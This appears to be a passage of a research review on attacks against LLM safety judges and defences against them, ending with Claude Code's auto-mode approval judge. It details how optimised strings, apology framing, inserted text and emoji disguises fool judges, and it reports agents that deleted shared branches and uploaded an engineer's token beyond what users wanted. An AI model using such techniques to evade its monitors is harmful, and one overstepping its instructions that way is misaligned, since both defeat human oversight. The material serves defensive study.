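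| Text added to the answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Successful string with its tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Plain instruction | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| String aimed at the justification | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| String aimed at the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The first two rows show that extra text alone hardly ever changes a verdict and that the tokens have to be in the right order. The figures for the justification attack also count reversed verdicts, so they don't show how often it produced a misleading justification. Its lower success makes sense, because the search had to serve several aims at once. This attack would still be the most dangerous for a person who relies on the judge's reasoning to catch errors, since it is meant to make the argument fit the wrong verdict.

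Maloyan and colleagues did not test swapping the order of the two answers, so some of the reversals may depend on that order. Their result for JudgeDeceiver is hard to reconcile with the 89% to 99% in the original tests. The two papers may have tested different attacks, because Maloyan and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver as a universal template that needs no access to the model's internals, whereas Shi and colleagues use the open model's gradients to compute a new string for each question and answer.

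Comparing texts may give judges some protection. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment by Raina and colleagues (2024) in which phrases of as few as four words raised the scores that judges gave to almost any text. The phrases were found using a small open model and also worked on larger ones, including GPT-3.5. Judges that scored texts one at a time were much easier to fool than judges that compared two. A gate normally has only one text to judge, so it has to use the method that is easier to fool.

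A gate has other advantages. Its users usually learn only whether it blocked them, which gives an attacker searching for an effective string far less information than exact probabilities would. The attacker's string must also leave the request intelligible to the protected model, or the attacker gains nothing. But an operator who uses an open-weight judge such as gpt-oss-safeguard loses some of this protection, because an attacker can download the same model and run the search on it in private.

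Commercial judges can also be misled. Al Masoud and colleagues describe tests by Li and colleagues (2025) on PAI-Judge, a grading service from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ordinary attacks failed, but combining optimised content with a long stretch of irrelevant text raised the average subscores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

### Tone and framing

Text can also mislead a judge without containing an instruction or a strange string. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether harmless style changes affect which of two answers a judge rates as safer. The study used 11 judges from five model families and 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm.

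In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that opened with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. The two were otherwise identical, so the correct verdict was a tie. The researchers scored bias as the percentage of pairs in which the judge rated the copy safer minus the percentage in which it rated the original safer. A score of 100 means the judge always rated the copy safer, and 0 means no bias.

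The other test was closer to ordinary use. The judge compared answers from two chatbots, and the researchers measured how much a chatbot's win rate changed when they put the apology in front of all its answers. They also measured the effect of the order of the answers. A negative number for this effect means the judge favoured the second answer.

| Judge | Apology, identical answers | Apology, change in win rate | Order, change in win rate |
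|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure is that an apology can shift preferences by up to 98%. This comes from a test in which the answers were identical except for the apology, so even a slight but consistent preference for apologies produces a score near 100. When the answers differed in substance, the largest shift was 15 points.

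The scoring formula for single-token verdicts shows why the two tests differ so much. Suppose an apology lowers the gap between a judge's "harmful" and "harmless" logits by 1. An answer that scored 0.95 for harm drops to 0.87, and a judge with a threshold of 0.5 still flags it. An answer that scored 0.60 drops to 0.36 and passes. Framing of this strength would get borderline answers past a gate, but not blatantly harmful ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not test judges that score one answer at a time, so the actual size of the effect on them is unknown.

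Other changes had less effect or the opposite effect. Lengthening an answer, or adding a friendly offer of further help, changed win rates by about 2 points at most. Adding a fake citation did not noticeably raise win rates with any judge, and it lowered some by up to 8 points. The judges may have learned to penalise unsupported sources, although the researchers do not settle on a reason.

A judge could agree well with people and still be biased towards answers that contain apologies. Across the 11 judges, agreement with the majority of three human annotators ranged from 62% to 71%, and on self-harm it was below 60% for all of them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which researchers often choose as judges, had the strongest bias towards apologies. If most safe answers in a validation set contain apologies, a judge that relies on apologies will agree with the human labels and appear to be judging safety.

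### Irrelevant content

Search engines use judges to score how well a passage answers a query. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) put unrelated sentences into relevant passages and had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B score the result from 0 to 3. They took the queries from two standard test sets for web search and repeated each insertion with five random sentences.

With one random sentence at the start, GPT-4o gave the top score to 53.2% of the passages and at least 2 points to 97.9%. It gave the top score less often when the sentence was in the middle (31.7%) or at the end (30.6%), although a person would notice a stray sentence most easily at the start. Adding a second random sentence didn't lower the scores. When GPT-4o had written the relevant passage itself, at about 200 words, it gave every altered passage the top score.

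When Tamber and Lin added the words of the query to an irrelevant passage, GPT-4o gave the passage the top score at most 0.2% of the time, so it evidently did more than match keywords. Small search models, which turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and compare them, were much easier to fool this way.

A high score for a passage with a stray sentence may not be a mistake, since the passage still answers the query and the judge's task was to score relevance. High scores are more troubling when the inserted sentence is hateful. Tamber and Lin inserted sentences from a collection of machine-generated hate speech, and GPT-4o still gave 41.4% of these passages the top score, compared with 63.1% of passages with random sentences of similar length. A search engine that relied on this judge could put hate speech at the top of its results.

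A safety judge needs to do the opposite and flag a long, otherwise harmless document for a single dangerous paragraph. The judges in BELLS-O mostly caught a harmful question surrounded by harmless ones. Tamber and Lin's result is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in judges that give one overall score for quality or helpfulness than in judges that look for violations.

### When an attack on the main model misleads the judge

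Most attackers want an answer from the protected model and may not think about the judge. Their attacks can still confuse the judge, because a model under attack may refuse and comply in the same paragraph, drift off the subject, or produce garbled text.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges recognise harm in such answers. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods. One method repeated the unmodified request many times, and another had a second model rewrite it. Two added optimised strings, one with feedback from a judge and one without. The fifth tried up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request.

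People then labelled 6,642 of the answers on a scale from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. The researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. They labelled 2,370 answers themselves and used paid labellers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with the harmful or harmless label in 95% of cases. The labels reflect whether the model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

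By these labels, 1,437 of the answers (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless; the paper swaps the two percentages. An automated judge called StrongREJECT had flagged all of them, so more than three-quarters of its flags were wrong.

The researchers next tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. They used 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. The paper reports the average accuracy of all four judges as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

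Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. For Llama's answers, JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. A perfect judge would do this 100% of the time and a random one 50%.

These results don't mean that judges guess at random on ordinary traffic, because the sample contains only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. It leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge would get right and keeps many harmless answers that look harmful to a model. Judges that learned similar associations from similar data will tend to fail on the same cases. The figures are more relevant to a judge in a cascade, which also sees only what an earlier check has flagged, although few operators would use a first stage like StrongREJECT.

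The attacks also explain only part of the judges' errors. The judges did about as badly on answers to unmodified requests, and for Llama these answers were among the hardest to judge. The clearest evidence that attacks matter comes from comparing two versions of the same optimised-string attack. On Llama's answers, JailJudge ranked the harmful answer higher 64% of the time when the attack used no feedback from a judge, and 48% of the time when it was refined with a judge's feedback. This fits the idea that refining an attack this way produces text that misleads judges, but the result covers only one judge and one model.

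Repetition makes judge errors worse. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a researcher who tries 1,000 versions of a request has a 63% chance of getting at least one false flag, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. The researcher would then report a successful jailbreak. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the attack that tried thousands of versions had the highest measured success rate, but ranked last after each attack's rate was multiplied by the judge's precision.

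When a judge is used as a gate, falsely flagging the answer to a jailbreak does little harm, since the user was asking for something dangerous anyway. But repeated attempts also raise the chance of a miss. A judge with a 95% detection rate misses 5% of harmful texts, so if its errors were independent, an attacker who submitted 14 variations would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one through. In practice the errors are not independent, and an operator can close the account after a few attempts.

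Some attackers target the judge as well as the main model. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a method by Wei and colleagues that gets the main model to scatter emoji through its harmful answer. The emoji break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, and cheerful ones also make the text seem less harmful. Across ten judges, this reduced the detection of unsafe answers by 12% on average, but under one particular jailbreak, the detection rate of ShieldLM, a model trained for safety judgements, fell from 71.9% to 3.5%.

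### Stronger and specialised judges

More capable models should be better at recognising attempts to manipulate them, and some evidence supports this. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted Maloyan and Namiot's attacks better than the smaller open models did. Al Masoud and colleagues report that, in Li and colleagues' tests, the two most effective kinds of attack succeeded about 70% of the time on GPT-4o, while one of them succeeded every time on three smaller models.

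Results on tone are mixed. In four of the five model families that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, an apology changed the win rate more when the smaller model was the judge, but GPT-4o mini was slightly less sensitive than the larger models in its family. In three families, the smaller model was also less affected by the order of the answers. In Tamber and Lin's test, GPT-4o gave top marks to passages with a stray sentence more than twice as often as Llama 3.1 8B did, although Llama's scores were lower in general and not necessarily better.

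More capable judges can be easier to mislead. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave judges almost empty answers, some of them a single punctuation mark, and asked whether they were correct. Judges as strong as GPT-4o accepted some of these answers at rates reaching 80% or more. The proposed explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself and then loses track of whether the answer it was given contains a solution. Larger models made this mistake more often, presumably because they can solve more of the problems.

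Zhao and colleagues largely fixed this by adding examples of empty answers, labelled "incorrect", to a judge's training data. The judge's false acceptances fell close to zero, and its other verdicts were still about as accurate as GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that specialised training can remove a known weakness, but ShieldLM's collapse shows that a specialised judge can still fail badly on a trick its training did not cover.

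Specialised training may also weaken a model's defences against instructions in the content. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard and the general gpt-oss models it came from on messages that conflict with the operator's instructions. In the hijacking test, the system message told the model not to write a certain phrase unless a secret condition was met, and the user message was designed to make the model write it anyway. Other tests used messages designed to extract a phrase, a password or the system message. The table shows how often each model followed the operator's instructions.

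| Test | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 78.0% | 72.8% | 63.9% | 51.2% |
| Forbidden phrase, system message | 91.2% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 64.2% |
| Forbidden phrase, developer message | 90.9% | 78.9% | 66.1% | 43.9% |
| Password, system message | 96.5% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| Password, developer message | 100.0% | 99.1% | 94.6% | 92.1% |
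| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2% | 99.3% | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Both safeguard models did worse than their base models at withholding a phrase and resisting hijacking. The drop was larger for the small model, which wrote the forbidden phrase more than half the time. The differences were small on passwords, and the large safeguard model was much better than its base model at keeping its instructions secret. The phrase and hijacking tests matter more for a judge, because an attacker who wants to get past it has to make it write the label for "harmless" and has little use for the text of the policy.

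OpenAI ran these tests with the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, and says more research is needed to explain the losses. A model may be less likely to follow instructions in a text when it is classifying that text under a policy in its system message than when it is in a conversation. But the prompt is arranged the same way in both cases, with the text to be judged in the user message. An operator therefore can't assume that a model trained to follow policies is harder to hijack, and should test both models on the actual classification task.

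Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones may be harder to mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts stayed steady when Weng and colleagues reworded its policy, but this is only weak evidence, because nobody had searched for wording that would change them.

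## Ways to protect a judge, and how far they hold

Researchers have tested most defences on judges that grade translations, search results or chatbot answers, and few on judges that block dangerous requests. Judges that block requests process mostly ordinary text, so a defence that stops attacks but causes many wrong verdicts on ordinary text is of little use for them.

### Marking content off from instructions

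The simplest defences change only the judge's prompt. An operator can put markers around the content, repeat the judge's instructions after it, or warn the judge that the content may contain instructions. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested these three defences and five others on a judge that scored deliberately poor machine translations in six language directions. An attack succeeded if it raised the score by more than the translation's real change in quality. Without a defence, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time.

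| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around the content | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Instructions repeated afterwards | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning in the instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Structured prompt format | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Filter for improbable text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| The same filter on short stretches | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Second language model as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
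| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |

For the two filters and the detector, the last column gives the share of harmless texts they let through to the judge. For the other defences, it measures how well they preserve the judge's normal scores.

Markers, repetition and warnings did not reduce attacks. The slight increases in attacks were about as large as the variation between language directions, so they are probably noise. The judge still reads one stream of tokens, and a marker only signals that some of them should be treated differently.

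The structured format separates instructions from content more strictly and deletes any reserved markers that the content's author has inserted. Li and colleagues report that it lowered the attack success rate by 6.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. But their figures for every other defence imply that 59.8% is the rate with no defence at all, so the reduction seems to have been measured from a different baseline. They applied the format without retraining the judge, and a model trained to respect the separation might do better.

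Changing the rest of the prompt can still make a judge harder to mislead. Li and colleagues divided judge prompts into six parts, such as the judge's role, the criteria and the output format, and used software to improve one part at a time. The resulting prompt resisted several attacks better than existing prompts did. Switching to a different judge model helped less predictably, and reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

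### Screening content before the judge reads it

Another approach is to stop manipulated text before it reaches the judge. The filters in the table reject text to which a language model assigns low probability. This catches many nonsense strings, but the filters also rejected more than half of the harmless texts. Splitting words into unusual tokens breaks attacks that depend on an exact sequence, but it interfered with ordinary judging even more.

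Li and colleagues consider the detector the best compromise. They average the attack success rate and the loss of normal judging, and the detector's 30.3% is the lowest of the eight defences. By the same formula, a judge with no defence would score slightly better, at 29.9%. The formula's equal weighting also suits a gate poorly. A detector that rejects a third of harmless texts would reject about 333,000 in a million, although an operator could send those texts to a stronger judge instead of blocking them. The acceptance rate varied widely between language directions, so the true figure could be much better or worse.

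Combining filters helps less than their separate results suggest, apparently because text that evades one filter is more likely to evade the others. Maloyan and Namiot tested a filter for improbable text, a search for phrases typical of injections, and a small classifier trained on attacks. Their adaptive attack evaded these filters 58.4%, 63.7% and 67.5% of the time, respectively. If the filters failed independently, the attack would evade all three about 25% of the time, but it did so 42.1% of the time. A plain instruction would be expected to evade all three 6% of the time, but it did so 18.5% of the time.

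The phrase search looks for English expressions, but an attacker can write in another language. In a short preliminary study from July 2026, *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues tested this on judges that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query. They inserted text in eight languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Vietnamese. Some insertions gave the judge instructions, while others only made the passage look more relevant.

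The study also tested PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model finds and removes injected text before the judge reads the passage. The table shows how often the judge rated a passage more relevant than human assessors did, with ranges covering the languages tested.

| Inserted text | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without screening** | | |
| None | 22% | 26% |
| Instruction in English | 69% | 54% |
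| Instruction in Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Instruction in six other languages | 18–28% | 31–54% |
| The query's own words | 25–31% | 30–38% |
| **With screening** | | |
| Instruction | 19–25% | 28–30% |
| The query's own words | 19–21% | 28–30% |
| Reworded query | 19–23% | 27–32% |
| Distracting text | 18–24% | 28–35% |

Screening removed instructions well in every language. PromptArmor at first left most of the inserted query words in place, because it did not classify them as an injection. When Vo and colleagues changed it to look for query words as well, it removed nearly all of them. The team then adapted the attack, using reworded queries and irrelevant text that resembled a natural passage, and some of this got past the modified defence.

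The multilingual injections have only a small effect after screening, although the abstract calls them "highly effective". The worst result for gpt-oss-20b is 25%, compared with 22% for untouched passages, though the paper's text gives this baseline as 19%. Only Qwen3-32B shows a clear rise, to as much as 35%. The defence may have caused some of that rise, because it sometimes deleted or altered legitimate text. The study gives no results for screened passages without an injection, so the effects of the defence and the injections can't be separated.

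Instructions in another language were far less effective against gpt-oss-20b than instructions in English. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Google's Gemini model. Translating the injections into German, Spanish, French or Chinese weakened 74% of them, but strengthened some that had seldom worked in English. Translation therefore helps an attacker mainly against filters that handle only English.

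A screening model also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can target it too. Screening for instructions doesn't catch a misleading tone or a reassuring frame, because neither contains an instruction to remove.

### Training the judge on attacks

Training can remove a weakness that developers know about, as it did for the judges that accepted almost empty answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues made extra training examples by cutting off model answers early. They used these fragments to train the judge not to accept an opening such as "let's solve this step by step" as a solution.

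The training covers only the tricks on the developers' list. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used software to search for new inputs of the same general kind. These inputs fooled six open judges more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 tests, compared with 54% to 72% for the earlier hand-picked list. This is only indirect evidence about trained judges, but it suggests that a short list leaves out many inputs that work.

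The developer can keep collecting new attacks, retraining the judge and testing it again. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular tests by people as well as automated ones, because a system tuned to artificial test cases can overfit to them. They also found that faults in the surrounding software can let attacks through. Training the judge won't help if the software fails to send it part of the conversation.

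### Panels of different judges

A panel combines several judges by majority vote, so an attack has to mislead more than half of them. Maloyan and Namiot recommend panels of five to seven different models, the strongest defence they tested. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Judges | Plain instruction | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, average of five models | 49.3% | 58.6% |
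| Three of the same architecture | 38.5% | 47.6% |
| Three of mixed architectures | 29.3% | 39.4% |
| Five of mixed architectures | 18.7% | 26.8% |
| Seven of mixed architectures | 12.4% | 19.3% |

The stated margins of error for the mixed panels are about two to four percentage points. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026), published in October, repeats the adaptive-attack figures with margins of five to seven points, as 200 trials would give. The trend is still clear with these wider margins.

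The panels' success is harder to explain. Voting improves on a single judge only if each judge is usually right, and a plain instruction misled three of the five listed models more than half the time. If those five voted and their errors were independent, the instruction would mislead a majority about 49% of the time, but the paper reports 18.7%. The paper names only five judge models but gives results for panels of seven, so the panels may have included other, more robust judges.

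The voting rule may account for some of the improvement. A panel needed at least 60% agreement to reach a decision. A bare majority of three votes was enough on a panel of five, but an attack on the largest panel had to win five of seven votes. The paper doesn't explain what happened when a panel reached no decision.

An attacker also doesn't have to build an attack from scratch for each model on the panel. Maloyan and Namiot tested whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on another. The commercial models in their tests were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

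| Attack developed on | Used on | Plain instruction | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | Another open model | 62.6% | 58.3% |
| Open model | Commercial model | 28.7% | 35.2% |
| Commercial model | Open model | 45.3% | 52.1% |
| Commercial model | Another commercial model | 25.2% | 31.8% |

Adaptive attacks aimed directly at the commercial models succeeded 44.3% of the time on average. An attack developed on a freely available model was about four-fifths as successful against them. The commercial models resisted better mainly because they were harder to mislead in general, and the attacker's lack of access to them mattered less.

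Even without an attacker, different judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics,

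n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies did not help much, and the two most strongly correlated judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more alike.

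People disagree about many of these pairs, which may exaggerate the problem. On the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth about 2.7 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a slightly better result, with ten open models worth about 3.5 independent judges, but varying the developer, the prompt or the training run did not remove shared errors. Neither study involved attacks, but the judges' shared errors suggest that they also share weaknesses, and an attacker would need to exploit only one of them.

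An operator can also change how it counts the panel's votes. Suppose each of three judges misses 30% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 1% |
| Block if at least two flag | 21.6% | 0.03% |
| Block if any flags | 2.7% | 3.0% |

A majority vote among three judges mostly reduces false alarms. Blocking a text when any judge flags it forces an attacker to mislead all three, but triples the false alarms. Both methods would help less if the judges tended to make the same errors, and the operator pays for three judges either way.

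### Combining the judge with a probe

A second check is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a judge and another check each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 5% get past both and the second check adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.39 between their misses, the average in Kohli's panel, about 2.1% would get past both.

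A probe is a promising second check because it reads the protected model's activations instead of the text. It doesn't follow instructions, so text addressed to the judge has no direct effect on it. An attacker gets a useful answer only if the protected model interprets the request correctly, and that interpretation may leave traces in the activations even when the wording hides the intent.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the combination on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about weapons of mass destruction. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers, one about a third the size of the other. Both classifiers read the text as a judge would, though neither is a judge with a written policy in its prompt. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

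The larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Together, the probe and the larger classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two classifiers used more compute but brought only a modest gain. The probe evidently missed different attacks from the larger classifier, even though it had learned from labels produced by another text classifier.

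The fall in successful attacks is direct evidence that the two checks often miss different attacks, which low correlation between their scores doesn't prove. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, so the results overstate how well the combinations work. The overstatement is probably small for the probe, since equal weights worked almost as well. A more practical drawback is that the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

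The production system, whose main attraction is its low computing cost, combines the two logits as

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

Suppose an attack lowers the classifier's logit to −2 while the probe's stays at 3. The combined logit is 0.75, which still indicates harm. If the attack lowers the classifier's logit to −5, the combined logit is −0.6, and the exchange passes at a threshold of zero. Averaging protects against a judge that is somewhat wrong, but a confidently wrong judge can still outweigh the probe. Averaging also applies only to exchanges that the probe has escalated.

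Anthropic paid outside participants to attack this system, with rewards of up to $35,000. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack succeeded on all eight target questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but one success is too few to estimate a precise rate. It is consistent with anything from about 0.01 to 2.8 vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts.

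Anthropic ran the test on its own product, and language models graded each answer against a list of points drawn from an unprotected model's answer. This is more specific than asking whether an answer seems harmful, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* showed that automated judges can be unreliable on answers produced under attack. A grader that missed a disguised answer would make the system look safer than it is. Experts outside the reward programme defeated the earlier two-stage version with substantial effort, although the programme's participants had found no attack that worked on every question.

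### Limiting attempts and acting on accounts

A small chance of success becomes a large one if an attacker can keep trying. The formula for repeated false flags applies here too. If each independent attempt has a 0.2% chance of getting through, the total chance grows as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 63% |

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who sends minor variations of a failed idea will succeed less often than the formula predicts, while one who learns from each refusal can succeed more often. Closing an account after five flagged attempts would keep this attacker near the top of the table. Making 500 attempts would then take about 100 accounts, so the protection depends on how hard the operator makes it to open new accounts.

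Limiting attempts helps only if the judge already stops nearly every one. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time. Some attacks need no practice. The most effective attack in Li and colleagues' tests used a fixed template and no feedback from the judge, and it raised the scores of poor translations 94.6% of the time.

Closing accounts also harms people whose messages the system has wrongly flagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages has about a 1.4% chance of receiving at least three flags, and a 0.02% chance of at least five, if the errors are independent. For many people the errors won't be independent. A toxicologist may ask similar questions every day and trigger the same error repeatedly, so an operator who counts flags should check what caused them before closing the account.

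A user's overall refusal rate is probably more informative than a single flag. Cunningham and colleagues used this rate to separate participants who were attacking the system from those using the free access for other purposes. They counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, which is 100 times the production system's refusal rate on ordinary traffic. They used this rule to count attempts and did not test it as a defence. An attacker could lower the rate by mixing in many harmless messages.

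Attackers who avoid all these limits may still get worse answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first disguise described earlier and to 49% with the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first disguise therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

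The loss matters more when a task has many steps. If a plan requires correct answers to five questions of this difficulty and errors are independent, the undisguised model gets all five right 22% of the time, compared with 3% under the milder disguise and 0.4% under the heavier one. An attacker without expert knowledge may not be able to tell which answers are wrong. The loss is smaller for an attacker who can check the answers, or who asks each question several times and compares the responses.

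Repeated attempts can also reduce this loss of quality, because the attacker can search for a disguise that damages the answers less. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a fixed loss to make up for a weak judge. The operator also shouldn't discount the one serious vulnerability found in the test of Anthropic's production system, because the test required detailed answers and the vulnerability had therefore already overcome much of this loss.

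### Sending uncertain cases to people

A person can decide cases that are difficult for a judge, provided the system can identify them. Disagreement within a panel is one possible signal, and it was a good one in Kohli's experiment, where the panel's verdict was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% when they did not.

The judges also disagreed often, on 681 of the 1,000 pairs. A system that sent all of these to people would have decided only 319 by itself, and 29 of those decisions would still have been wrong. Clearer cases would cause fewer disagreements, but comparing the judges would still not reveal errors they all make.

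A single judge's confidence is a signal that takes less computation to obtain. Kohli cites a framework by Jung and colleagues (2025) that uses it to decide when to consult a person and can guarantee a chosen level of agreement with human verdicts. This guarantee depends on new cases resembling those used to set the confidence level. An attacker looks for cases that differ, and a successful attack can make the judge give a wrong verdict with high confidence. Having people check a small random sample of confident verdicts would reveal some of these failures, though usually too late to stop the first ones.

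Human reviewers judge more independently of one another than models do. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of human annotators.

The number of cases limits how much human reviewers can do. In the earlier example, the filter sends 50,090 of every million requests to the judge. If the judge sent 1% of those to a reviewer who spent three minutes on each, a million requests would require about 25 hours of review. The operator would also have to hold or refuse each of the requests sent for review until someone had read it. Decisions about accounts can usually wait longer, and a reviewer who sees a user's whole history may recognise a series of attempts that looked harmless one message at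 a time.

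## A deployed example: a judge that approves an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked the user for permission before almost every change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users approved 93% of these requests, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could also turn the requests off, which left them with no check.

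In auto mode, a judge model decides whether to approve an AI agent's actions in place of the user. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode for all interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283 onwards.

Anthropic tuned the judge mainly to stop the agent's own mistakes. In one logged incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. Both agents were trying to help and went further than the user wanted, without anyone having attacked them.

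### The path of an action

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", as in one of Anthropic's examples. The agent may start by reading some files, which Claude Code allows without consulting the judge because a fixed list exempts tools that can't change anything. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review and undo those edits with version control. Users can add their own permission rules, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the judge.

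Nearly everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project. When the agent tries to delete the old branches from the shared server, the judge first answers with a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. It is instructed to err towards blocking. If the answer is "no", the command runs. If it is "yes", the same model receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. Because the rest of the prompt is unchanged, the second call can reuse almost all of the computation from the first. In the March version, the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

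The prompt contains a fixed set of instructions and three parts that users can edit: what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. The fixed instructions tell the judge to consider what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge has to evaluate the script as well. The judge must also treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. If the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete the shared copies, the judge should block the deletion because the request didn't mention those copies and the deletion is irreversible.

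The agent then receives the refusal with a reason and can try something safer, such as deleting only the copies on the user's own computer. A single false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

*SWE-BENIGN*, a dataset from August 2026, reports a test of 4,000 harmless actions from real Claude Code sessions. Under a re-implementation of auto mode's routing, 2,110 of them would have gone to the judge, nearly all of them shell commands. If the one-token check flagged 8.5% of those, the rate Anthropic reports for harmless actions, about 45 of every 1,000 actions in the sample would need written reasoning. The sample comes from only 61 users, so other users' shares could be quite different. Anthropic describes the extra token use as small, and in August it stopped charging for it on the plans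 where auto mode became the default.

### What the judge does not read

Before each check, Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of its tools from the record, so the judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. This is a simple defence against the attacks described earlier, because the removed text can't mislead the judge.

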